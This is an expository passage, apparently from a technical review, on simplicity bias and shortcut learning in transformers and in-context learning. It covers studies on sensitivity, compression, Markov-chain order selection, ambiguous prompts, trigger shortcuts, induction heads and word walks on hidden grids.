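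One could instead train the model to abort as soon as the target becomes unreachable. On a path-star graph, the model would then have to judge from the leading node whether its arm ends at the target, which is the lookahead problem it failed to learn. Feng and colleagues chose to flag invalid steps partly because those labels are easy to produce, since checking one edge doesn't require solving the rest of the path.

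## Simplicity preference in models trained to learn in context

The shortcuts described so far form while gradient descent adjusts a model's weights. A model that learns a task from examples in its prompt keeps the same weights throughout. If the prompt pairs "2 5 7" with 7 and "1 3 8" with 8, the model's next answer still shows whether it is copying the last number or finding the largest. Several researchers argue that models also prefer simple rules in this setting. To say that this is the same bias as in training could mean any of three things:

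- **The same preference.** When the examples fit both a simple rule and a complex one, the model follows the simple one.
- **The same cause.** Whatever makes training favor simple functions also makes the model favor simple rules in its prompt.
- **The same harm.** The preference leads the model to wrong answers on tasks it was supposed to learn.

Any of these can be true without the others. For instance, a model might prefer simple rules because most of its training tasks were simple, and that preference might be justified.

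### What training favors

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, studied functions that take a string of bits and return one bit. They measured a function's complexity by its sensitivity,

$$\mathcal{S}(f) = \Pr_{x,\,i}\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. This is the chance that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output. The parity of all the bits has a sensitivity of 1, and a function chosen at random has about 0.5. For strings of 40 bits, the parity of four particular bits has 0.1, and copying the first bit has 0.025.

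Transformers with random weights mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs with random weights. When trained on 1,000 strings with random labels, both kinds of network started with low-sensitivity functions and moved to more sensitive ones. Once they fitted all the labels, the transformers computed less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. The transformers' preference for low-sensitivity functions therefore comes at least partly from their architecture.

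The preference helped in these experiments. When the correct function depended on only a few bits and 10% of the training labels were wrong, transformers still generalized almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings.

The preference can do harm when the errors are in the inputs instead of the labels. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings with randomly flipped bits and tested them on clean strings. The transformers did well on parities of a few bits and majorities of an odd number of bits, but typically failed on random functions of a few bits, even when their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

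For example, suppose that the correct output is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and that each bit the model sees has a 25% chance of being wrong. Even when the model sees three ones, the chance that all three are correct is only $0.75^3$, or about 42%, so the best prediction on noisy data is always 0. This function is simpler than the correct one and is wrong on one clean string in eight. The noise contributes as much to this result as the simplicity preference does, because any learner that minimized its error on the noisy strings would also always predict 0.

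### How much data a complex rule needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will give up a simple rule for a complex one. They treat learning as a way to send a set of labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model $p$, which costs $L(p)$ bits, and then uses its predictions to encode the labels. A label to which the model gives probability $p(y \mid x)$ costs $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ bits, so good predictions are cheap. For $N$ examples, the best model on average is

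$$\hat p_N = \arg\min_{p}\left[L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)$ is the number of extra bits per label that the model needs compared with the true probabilities $p^*_x$. The model's own cost is fixed, while the cost of its errors grows with the data. A learner of this kind should switch from a simple rule to a complex one once the saving on the labels exceeds the added cost of the model. Unlike the conjecture that transformers learn the shortest program that fits, this account also covers rules that fit the data imperfectly.

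To test the prediction, they trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right label, and its color gave the right label 75% of the time. A label then costs about 0.81 bits with the color rule and nothing with the shape rule. Suppose, for illustration, that describing the color rule takes 50 bits and describing the shape rule takes 1,000. The total costs in bits are then:

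| Images | No rule, labels sent as they are | Color rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 131 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 456 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,673 | 1,000 |

With fewer than about 265 images, listing the labels, which amounts to memorizing them, gives the shortest description. Color is then the best rule up to about 1,170 images, and shape is best beyond that.

More data can also make a model less reliable. In another version, shape gave the right label only 85% of the time. Each image also carried one of many watermarks, which determined how to interpret the color, so the watermark and color together always gave the right label. If the watermark rule took 5,000 bits to describe, it would replace the shape rule at about 6,600 images. A network that made this switch would do better on similar images but could fail on images with unfamiliar watermarks.

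The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all versions. The networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. The paper's text reports that adding watermark patterns delays the switch, as the formula predicts, but a figure caption states the opposite.

The theory is partly circular, because Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's complexity from the number of examples a network needs to learn it alone. Networks would therefore be expected to favor simple rules when data is scarce. But the theory also uses measurements of each feature alone to predict the point at which a network switches rules, and that prediction could have been wrong. So far they have tested it only on small networks and on features that are easy to separate.

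The path-star task shows that a preference for short descriptions can't explain every shortcut. When a graph has two arms, a model that guesses the leading node loses one bit per graph. Over the 100 million graphs that Frydenlund generated for each of his models, tracing the arm backwards would save 100 million bits, far more than it takes to describe the repeated lookup this requires. An ideal compressor would therefore learn the lookup. Frydenlund's models did not, because gradient descent doesn't find this rule even though it is short.

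### What next-token loss rewards in a prompt

Marty and colleagues measure a rule's cost with prequential coding, which also provides a way to analyze in-context learning. A learner predicts the first item in a dataset, sees it, predicts the second, and so on. The cost of the dataset is the sum of the costs of these predictions:

$$L_{\text{preq}}(D; T) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p_{T(d_1, \dots, d_i)}(d_{i+1})$$

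Here $T$ is the learner, and $p_{T(d_1, \dots, d_i)}$ is the model it has formed after $i$ items.

This sum penalizes complexity without measuring it directly. Suppose that after seeing $k$ ones in $n$ bits, a learner predicts a one with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. For eight ones in a row, its probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. Their product is 1/9, which gives a total loss of about 3.2 bits. Another learner keeps separate tallies for odd and even positions, in case they follow different patterns. It treats the same bits as two runs of four ones and gives each run a probability of 1/5, for a total loss of about 4.6 bits. Both learners can describe a string of ones equally well, but the more flexible learner needs more data to predict ones with high probability.

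Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that this sum equals the next-token loss when the training sequence is a series of examples. The weights act as the learner, and the model's internal state after reading some examples contains the rule inferred from them. Training on many such sequences therefore rewards a model for inferring rules that predict well after few examples. Given the usual link between compression and simplicity, these rules should tend to be simple.

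The argument depends on three assumptions. The training data must contain many different tasks, because a model could otherwise memorize the datasets. The learner must be simple, because the total number of bits needed to send the data includes a description of the learner. And what the model has learned about inferring rules must carry over to new tasks, which the training loss does not guarantee.

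The argument was tested on transformers trained in two ways. One group predicted the label of a new input, as in ordinary in-context learning. The other predicted the label of an input already in the prompt, which rewards fitting the examples but not generalizing from them. Both groups had to compress the prompt into a short summary, so the second could not look the label up. The first group predicted new labels better on linear functions, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind when there were few examples, but the groups did equally well when there were many. On noisy data from straight lines and cubic curves, the second group fitted needlessly complicated polynomials to 15 points, while the first stayed closer to the true curves.

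Elmoznino and colleagues also found that the in-context learner underfitted on Mastermind with many examples, and an ordinary network trained from scratch by gradient descent did better. Results depended heavily on the architecture. Among the in-context learners tested on Mastermind, only a transformer without the compressed summary did well, while state-space models did better on sequences that imitate some statistics of language. GPT-4, now an old model, did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that ignores the guesses and bases its predictions on how often each result has come up so far.

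This loss is the same sum that teacher forcing minimizes, but it has a different effect here. In the path-star task, it rewards the model for reading the next node from an answer that it won't have at test time. In a prompt full of examples, the earlier items are also available at test time, and the model is meant to learn from them. The Clever Hans form of the harm therefore doesn't arise here, whatever one concludes about the simplicity preference.

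The argument also doesn't show that a model will prefer rules that a person would call simple. The loss rewards accurate prediction from few examples on the tasks in the training data. If those tasks were all complicated in the same way, the model could do well without giving any weight to simpler rules.

### First-order and third-order chains

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) test for the preference directly in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, using random sequences over a three-symbol alphabet generated by Markov chains. The probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol in a first-order chain, and on the last three in a third-order chain. Every first-order chain is also a third-order chain in which the two older symbols make no difference, so no sequence can rule out a third-order chain.

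A transformer was trained on sequences of 300 symbols, half generated by first-order Markov chains and half by third-order chains. Each sequence had new random transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself to predict well. Its predictions came to match how often each symbol had followed the current symbol in first-order sequences, and how often each had followed the last three symbols in third-order sequences. The predictions of a similar model trained on first-order and second-order chains also matched the correct order.

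Deora and colleagues explain the choice with Bayes' rule. The best possible predictor combines the predictions for each order $s$, weighted by how probable that order is given the sequence $X$:

$$p(x_{T+1} \mid X) = \sum_s p(s \mid X)\, p(x_{T+1} \mid X, s)$$

Both orders are equally common in training, so the weights depend only on how probable each order makes the sequence. For $V$ symbols and a long sequence of length $T$,

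$$\ln p(X \mid s) \approx F_s(X) - \frac{V^s (V-1)}{2}\ln T$$

$F_s(X)$ is the sum of the log probabilities of the symbols in $X$, where each symbol's probability is how often it follows the preceding $s$ symbols in $X$. This term measures how well order $s$ fits, and the other term penalizes complexity. The penalty arises because a more complex family spreads its probability over many more possible sequences, so each gets less.

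With three symbols, a first-order chain has 3 × 2 = 6 free probabilities and a third-order chain has 27 × 2 = 54. Since $\ln 300 \approx 5.7$, the penalties are about 17 and 154. If both chains fit a first-order sequence equally well, the difference of 137 favors the first-order chain by odds of $e^{137}$ to one.

That figure is much too high, because 300 symbols is a short sequence for this formula. Each three-symbol history comes up only about 11 times, and the third-order fit gains around 24 by matching chance fluctuations. When all symbols are equally likely and every history comes up equally often, an exact calculation gives an average gap of about 13, which still favors the first order by several hundred thousand to one.

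The approximation is also wrong for third-order sequences of this length. The random chains used here have an average uncertainty of about 0.83 per symbol, and the maximum for a three-symbol alphabet is 1.10. Knowing the right order can therefore reduce the total uncertainty over 300 symbols by at most about 80, which is less than the difference in penalties. The transformer still recognized third-order sequences, so it follows Bayes' rule more closely than the approximation does. The discrepancy disappears for longer sequences, because the reduction grows in proportion to $T$ while the penalty grows only with $\log T$.

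Linear regression gave a similar result. Each prompt listed inputs with $d$ numbers and an output equal to a weighted sum of them. In half of the training tasks, the last $d/2$ weights were zero. With at least $d/2$ examples but fewer than $d$, many sets of weights fit perfectly. For instance, if $d = 2$ and the only example is the input (1, 1) with output 2, the simple solution puts all the weight on the first number and predicts 0 for (0, 1). The usual unrestricted solution is the one with the smallest weights, which are 1 and 1 here, and it predicts 1. When the examples came from a task with the zero weights, the transformer stayed close to the simple solution. But the zeros were always in the same places in training, which gave the transformer an advantage because it could learn their positions.

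### Where the preference comes from

These tests show the same preference for simplicity as in training, but the cause is at least partly different. Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on third-order chains and then gave them first-order sequences. The models still used the frequencies after the last three symbols. Models trained only on second-order chains likewise kept using the frequencies after the last two. In linear regression, a model trained only on tasks that use all the weights never favored the simpler solution, in which half the weights are zero. These models had the same architecture and training method as those that preferred simple rules, so the tendency of transformers to learn simple functions is not enough to produce a preference for simple rules in the prompt. The training tasks must also include some for which the simple rule is correct.

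Other variations fit this account. A model trained on first-order and third-order chains used third-order frequencies on fourth-order sequences. On second-order sequences, its predictions did not clearly match any one order. It had learned to choose between the two orders in its training data rather than a general procedure for finding the right order.

The bias during training still matters because it affects which options the model learns at all. In one comparison, the smallest transformer learned to handle first-order sequences but never third-order ones, while larger models learned both, and faster. Models still learned to handle first-order sequences when these made up only a tenth of the training data. As that share grew, third-order sequences became harder to learn, and models tended to treat them as first-order. Larger training batches reduced this problem.

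A model that treats a third-order sequence as first-order makes worse predictions, so the simplicity preference is harmful in this case. It looks much like an ordinary shortcut, because a simple rule handles most of the training data and the model never properly learns the more complex one. More examples in the prompt would not fix this, since the model has no better rule to switch to.

LSTMs showed a weaker preference for simplicity than transformers and needed far more capacity to choose the right order. Architecture therefore has some influence even when the training tasks are the same.

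### A test on GPT-4

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, whose training they did not control. They gave it strings of five to seven bits, each with a label that fitted two rules. The simple rule was to copy the first bit, and the complex rule was to take the majority of three particular bits. For example, if the three bits are the second, fourth and fifth, both rules give 11010 the label 1 and 00101 the label 0. The rules gave different labels for the final string. For 10100, copying gives 1 and the majority gives 0.

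Across 50 prompts per setting, GPT-4's answers mostly matched the copying rule. When the examples fit only the majority rule, its answers matched that rule more often, so it was not simply unable to use the more complex rule.

This is evidence of the same preference in a large pretrained model, but only for one pair of rules. Copying the first bit is simpler than the majority rule in several ways, since it uses fewer bits, requires no counting and depends on the most conspicuous position. The majority rule also does not include copying as a special case, whereas third-order chains include first-order ones.

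Bayes' rule also gives only a weak reason for the choice. Suppose the rule is equally likely in advance to copy one bit or to take the majority of three, and the examples leave only one rule of each kind. With five bits, there are 5 ways to copy and 10 possible majorities, so copying is favored by only 2 to 1. With seven bits, the odds are 5 to 1. Any stronger preference would have to come from GPT-4's training or architecture, and this test can't separate the two.

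### Memorizing tasks or learning them

During training, a model has to learn some way of using its prompt before it can choose between rules in it. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study which way a model learns when the training data contains a fixed number $D$ of tasks. In one of their settings, each task is an urn with a certain mix of colored balls, and the model predicts the next draw from the previous ones.

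They compare trained transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the draws come from one of the $D$ training urns and infers which one. The generalizing predictor allows for any mix of balls. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%, and six of ten draws are red. The memorizing predictor gives the first urn a probability of about 99%, so it gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. The generalizing predictor gives it 7/12, or about 58%. If the draws come from a new urn, the second estimate is likely to be much better.

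Transformers moved between these two strategies. With more training tasks, they behaved more like the generalizing predictor. With a moderate number of tasks and longer training, they often generalized at first and later went over to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance after $N$ training steps with the formula

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

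Memorizing dominates when $\eta$ is positive. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ represents how much more complex it is. Complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorizing predictor needs a list of urns, which gets longer with every urn, whereas the generalizing predictor needs no list.

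As in Marty and colleagues' theory, a fixed penalty for complexity competes with a benefit that grows with training. Here, though, the simple strategy is the one that works on new tasks, and too much training can lead the model away from it. The formula also implies that the time until a model switches to memorizing grows superlinearly with the complexity term. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling that term would quadruple the time. In the experiments, the time did grow superlinearly with the number of tasks.

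With only three fitted constants, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the account closely predicted the transformers' outputs in the urn task, linear regression and a classification task. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Wider networks memorized more, which corresponds to a smaller $\beta$ in the formula, so the penalty on complexity may be weaker in larger models. The account covers only settings in which two strategies explain nearly all of the model's behavior. Wurgaft and colleagues also see a crucial limitation in how it links compressed code length to what is hard for a transformer.

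This is a preference in training, because the weights are still changing as the model moves from one strategy to the other. It helps determine how the finished model will use its prompt. But learning the generalizing strategy does not by itself teach a model to choose the simpler of two rules, as results from the transformers trained only on third-order chains showed.

### When the simplest rule becomes a shortcut

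In the Markov chain tests, the simple rule is the correct choice because a sequence that looks first-order almost certainly came from a first-order chain. The simple rule also gives more accurate estimates from the same data. With 300 symbols, each current symbol appears about 100 times, so an estimate of a true probability of 1/3 is typically off by about 0.05. Each three-symbol history appears only about 11 times, which raises the typical error to about 0.14. A model that always used the most flexible rule would therefore make worse predictions on these sequences, even though that rule can describe them perfectly.

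With very short sequences, the same policy will sometimes lead the model to treat a third-order chain as first-order. This is wrong for the particular sequence but reasonable, because the model has too little evidence to estimate 27 separate sets of probabilities.

The preference leads to a shortcut when the examples fit both the intended rule and a simpler one that gives different answers on other inputs. In the prompt with the lists "2 5 7" and "1 3 8", the examples fit copying the last number and finding the largest equally well, so by Bayes' rule the relative probabilities of the two rules stay the same as before the prompt. If copying was more common in the tasks the model learned from, the model should choose copying. Its answers for unsorted lists will then often be wrong, but only because whoever wrote the prompt meant the largest number and happened to list the numbers in order.

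If the prompt also pairs "6 3 1" with 6, copying no longer fits, and a model that weighs the rules correctly should drop it at once, unless it allows for mistakes in the examples. No example can rule out the edge lookup in the path-star task, because the lookup gives the right next node in every graph.

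## Shortcuts in the prompts of pretrained language models

Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples that fit two rules, then a string for which the rules gave different results. The same kind of test works on ordinary text, where nobody knows exactly which tasks a model was trained on. The competing rules can be very different. For example, one might depend on a review's sentiment and the other on its last punctuation mark.

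### Ambiguous examples

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts whose labels fit more than one rule. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 is a positive movie review and every text labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. Given a positive restaurant review, a model that goes by sentiment answers 1 and a model that goes by topic answers 0.

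If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two features and $f(x)$ is the model's answer for text $x$, the measure is

$$h_1\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x) = h_1(x)\right]$$

where $D$ contains only texts on which the features disagree. The accuracies for $h_1$ and $h_2$ add up to 100%, so 50% means no preference. Each prompt had 16 examples in random order, eight per label, and each test set had 1,200 texts.

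Both versions of GPT-3 generally followed sentiment rather than topic, length, capital letters, the final punctuation mark or the presence of the word "food". A program can check for an exclamation mark by looking at one character, whereas judging sentiment requires some grasp of the whole text, so the favored feature need not be the simplest to compute. Sentiment may still have been the simplest feature for GPT-3 to use, since it had presumably learned to represent sentiment long before it saw the prompt. Alternatively, its training data may have contained far more texts sorted by sentiment than by punctuation, which on the Bayesian account would also favor sentiment. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

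The preference for meaning did not hold on every task. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the base model tended to use shallow cues like shared words, while the version also trained to follow instructions preferred the intended feature. On toxic comments, neither version showed a clear preference. The two versions also had different pretraining data, so instruction training may not fully explain the difference between them.

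Si and colleagues then tried to change which feature the models preferred. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", stated the rule in an instruction, or added an explanation to every example. For comparison, they also included examples that fit only the intended feature. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended feature, averaged over tasks. The "standard" columns leave out sentiment analysis, where the models already preferred the standard feature.

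| Prompt | Base model, standard feature intended | Instruction-trained, standard intended | Base model, alternative intended | Instruction-trained, alternative intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful labels | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Some unambiguous examples | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

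The last row is the most surprising. A learner that weighed the two rules correctly would abandon the one that some examples contradict, but the instruction-trained model only went from preferring the standard feature to having almost no preference. In some cases it did worse than this average suggests. When the intended feature was punctuation, it kept following sentiment despite instructions and contradicting examples. The model may fall short partly because it lacks the needed ability, since a model that is bad at judging length can't follow a rule about length even when told to.

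### Planted triggers

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut" to every prompt example with one label, for instance to all the positive reviews. This trigger then predicted the label just as well as the sentiment did. At test time, they added it to texts with the other label and measured how much accuracy fell.

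GPT-2 large mostly followed the trigger. On one set of movie reviews, its accuracy fell from 63% to 22% with a trigger word. The OPT models, a family that Meta released in 2022, relied on it less. These are averages over their four classification tasks, in percentage points:

| OPT model, parameters | Accuracy without trigger | Loss with trigger word | Loss with trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
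| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

With a trigger word, the OPT models still got 71% to 77% of the altered texts right, consistent with GPT-3's preference for sentiment. With a trigger sentence, they got only slightly more than half right.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models use shortcuts more, but the averages support this only weakly. With trigger words, the increase with size comes almost entirely from the largest model, and with trigger sentences there is hardly any. They also cite the smaller GPT-2, which lost about one point with a trigger word while GPT-2 large lost 34. But the smaller model was guessing even without a trigger, so it had learned neither rule from the prompt.

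The OPT models' accuracy changed by less than five points when only the examples contained a trigger, so the triggers themselves did little damage to the text. Triggers at the end of a text had the largest effect. A writing style, such as Shakespearean English, also worked as a trigger, and a real set of examples could easily contain such a cue by accident.

In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in a single example did more harm than a trigger in all four examples with the same label. This is hard to explain as a sensible weighing of evidence, because one occurrence is weaker evidence for a rule than four. Copying from the one conspicuous match might produce this effect, but the experiment doesn't test that.

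The accuracies of GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT are now of historical interest. These experiments were limited to 16 examples per prompt and to answers without written reasoning, but prompts can now hold thousands of examples, and models can write out their reasoning before they answer. More examples help only if the rules give different answers on some of them. Written reasoning may help a model detect the ambiguity, but it can't reveal which rule the user meant.

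### Patterns made of random tokens

With reviews, a model may recognize a task it already knows. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, wanted to find out whether a model can also pick up a pattern it has never seen, and if so whether it applies the pattern like a symbolic procedure, which works the same way on any symbols. They built four tasks from random tokens, which the training text almost certainly doesn't contain in that order. They used Llama 3 models and ten Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and come with saved copies from throughout their training. These are accuracies in percent:

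| Task | Setting | Pythia, 12 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence of ten tokens | Exact repeat | 99.9 | 100 |
| Same, with different random tokens inserted in each copy | 5 inserted | 84.4 | 97.3 |
| | 10 inserted | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Output the token at a fixed position among four | First | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| | Second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| | Third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
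| | Last | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Label a sequence by which of two tokens it contains | No other tokens | 99.4 | 100 |
| | 10 other tokens | 66.9 | 71.8 |

Memorized text can't explain the near-perfect copying, but the models fall well short of a general procedure on the other tasks. A program can pick the second of four tokens as easily as the last, yet the Pythia model did about as well on the middle positions as choosing one of the four at random would. A likely reason is that the first token always follows the semicolon that ends the previous example, and the last always comes just before the arrow that introduces the answer. A model can find either by its neighbor without counting, which would be a shortcut in the prompt that works for two of the four positions.

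Models also copied rare tokens less reliably. Niu and colleagues couldn't count how often each token appears in the training text, so they used its number in the model's vocabulary as a stand-in. The usual method for building a vocabulary adds common character sequences first, so tokens with higher numbers tend to be rarer. Accuracy on exact repeats fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of about −0.76 for the largest Pythia model. This contradicts the claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that models complete such patterns whatever the tokens are.

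Frequency is probably not the only cause. The models did better on complete English words than on any range of the vocabulary, even the most common tokens, so being a whole word seems to matter too. The drop also doesn't rule out an internal matching procedure. An induction head has to recognize that two tokens are the same, and it could fail on a rare token that the model represents poorly. The results are therefore evidence against a procedure that works equally well on all tokens, but they are compatible with an algorithm that receives poor representations of some tokens.

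More training and larger models did not eliminate the gap between common and rare tokens. The ability to copy appeared between training steps 512 and 1,000, starting with common tokens. The gap then shrank until about step 20,000 and stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 143,000. It was similar in all the Pythia models large enough to copy. Performance developed differently on two other tasks, which also required stored knowledge. Translating single words from examples improved gradually with training and model size. Progress was erratic on the other task, which was to name a country's new capital if it swapped capitals with another country. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so these results can't establish what happens at the scale of current leading models.

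Induction heads matter for more than random tokens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model of about 3 billion parameters with two that reuse their layers. One started with few layers and repeatedly duplicated some of them during training, while the other ran part of its network twice. Disabling the strongest induction heads lowered performance on tasks with examples in the prompt, with a larger drop in the models that reuse layers. Heads that carry a summary of the task also remained important, so copying explains only part of this kind of learning.

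Kapl and colleagues also trained small models on image labels that a model could either copy from matching examples in the prompt or memorize. The models first learned to use the prompt, but this ability declined as they memorized the labels. Models that reused layers kept more of this ability than an ordinary model with the same number of layers. How much a model relies on its prompt therefore depends on its architecture and how long it has trained, even when copying and memorizing both fit all the training data.

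### A walk on a hidden grid

In the path-star task, the model can look up each later node from the one just revealed. The closest analogue in a prompt is a random walk. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words on a 4×4 grid and generated a long sequence by moving at random from each word to a neighboring one. They gave Llama 3.1 the sequence but not the grid, and scored the model at each point by the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbors on the grid.

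If "apple" and "bird" are neighbors, the sequence will probably contain "apple bird" somewhere. When "apple" appears again, a model that copies the word that followed it last time will predict "bird", which is always a valid step. It can do this without representing where either word lies on the grid.

Park and colleagues think the model does more than this. They averaged its internal vectors for each word and projected the averages onto the two directions in which they varied most. After enough of the walk, the 16 points formed a recognizable grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy,

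$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for word $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighboring words have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which they take as a sign that the model finds the structure of the grid and then uses it to predict valid steps.

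They considered copying as an alternative. If a graph has $n$ words and a model can name a valid neighbor of any word it has already seen, its expected accuracy after $l$ words is about

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For a grid of 25 words, this gives 87% after 50 words. A stricter version requires two sightings. Neither curve matched Llama's accuracy, which rose slowly at first and then much faster. But both curves assume perfect copying after one or two sightings, so the mismatch rules out only that kind of copying. Llama could still be copying unreliably and improving as the same pairs recur.

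### Copying or a map

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested the copying explanation by switching off attention heads in the same Llama model. With all heads working, accuracy on the 4×4 grid reached about 90%. It fell to about 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads and to about 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, on which the induction heads depend. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left accuracy at about 85%. Guessing at random among the 16 words would score 19%, because a word has three neighbors on average.

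The model lost most of its accuracy without the induction heads, but the grid was still visible in its vectors, so having a grid there is not enough for the model to predict valid steps. The grid did lose its shape without the previous-token heads.

Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of those previous-token heads. They add information about the preceding word to the current one, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbor. To imitate this, the post gives each word a random vector $e_i$ and mixes in the average of its neighbors' vectors once:

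$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbors of word $i$. Neighboring words now contain parts of each other's vectors, and words two steps apart share a neighbor. Projected in the same way, the mixed vectors form a grid, although nothing has computed a position for any word.

This simplified model doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of a sequence. Real heads also transform the information they copy, rather than simply adding one vector to another.

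An experiment in jackransome's blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* complicates the by-product explanation. Removing the three directions that best captured the grid lowered accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. The model therefore uses information in those directions. The replication used only ten walks on a single arrangement of words and was not peer reviewed.

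Even if the result holds up, it doesn't show that the model uses a map. If the grid comes from a record of each word's predecessor, removing it also removes part of what an induction head reads. jackransome found that the damage was greater when the two strongest copying heads were also off, so the directions matter for more than those two heads, but other copying heads could still use them. Turning off 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the directions as well lowered it to 20%, which is too close to guessing to separate the two effects.

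### Questions that recalled steps can't answer

A better test is a question whose answer never directly follows the given word in the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a random walk and then pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two places down the grid. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. No single step of the walk connects a word to the one two places below it, so the model can't find the answer by recalling what followed the word. It can find the answer with a map of the grid, using the example pairs to tell which direction counts as down.

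Four open-weight models, three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, did poorly on most versions of this task even though their vectors reflected the grid. Their best scores were around 40%, on the 4×4 grid. Some of the models scored above 75% on that grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so they could often learn the rule if they were given the layout.

Even 40% may overstate how well the models used a map. A 4×4 grid has eight pairs of words two places apart vertically, and each of the 16 words belongs to exactly one pair. The prompt shows six pairs and asks about a word from a seventh, so a model that guesses among the three remaining words is right a third of the time. Lepori and colleagues calculate a similar baseline of 33% for the one-step rule, where a model can pick any neighbor it saw in the walk. They don't report a baseline for the two-step rule, and it is unknown whether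 the models used elimination.

Another of their experiments fits the copying explanation well. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was at the start of their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although their vectors reflected the hidden structure just as well. In the second case, formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the answer, so the current token is no longer a grid word that an induction head could match. Lepori and colleagues describe the vectors as largely inert, meaning the model encodes the structure but can't readily use it for something new.

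They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reason in writing before they answer. These were leading models in 2025 but have since been overtaken. They did much better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates, so learning the rule was not the obstacle. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually recognized a grid of the right size, but the scoring did not check whether they had put the words in the right places.

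With written reasoning, a model should be able to solve this problem by listing each word's neighbors, starting from a corner and rebuilding the grid row by row. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did worse, but Flash sometimes did substantially better. The models therefore did not reliably use written reasoning to carry out a procedure for recovering the map.

These results make copying the better explanation for valid steps in the walk, at least in Llama 3.1. Copying isn't necessarily a mistake there, because every recalled step is correct and the user asked only for a valid next word. It becomes harmful when the model must also use the same prompt to answer a question that needs the whole structure, much as the edge lookup is harmful only for the leading node.

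### Solved path-star problems as examples

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 solved path-star problems as examples, but the model had to name only the leading node. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether examples with whole arms would lead a model to rely on the edge lookup.

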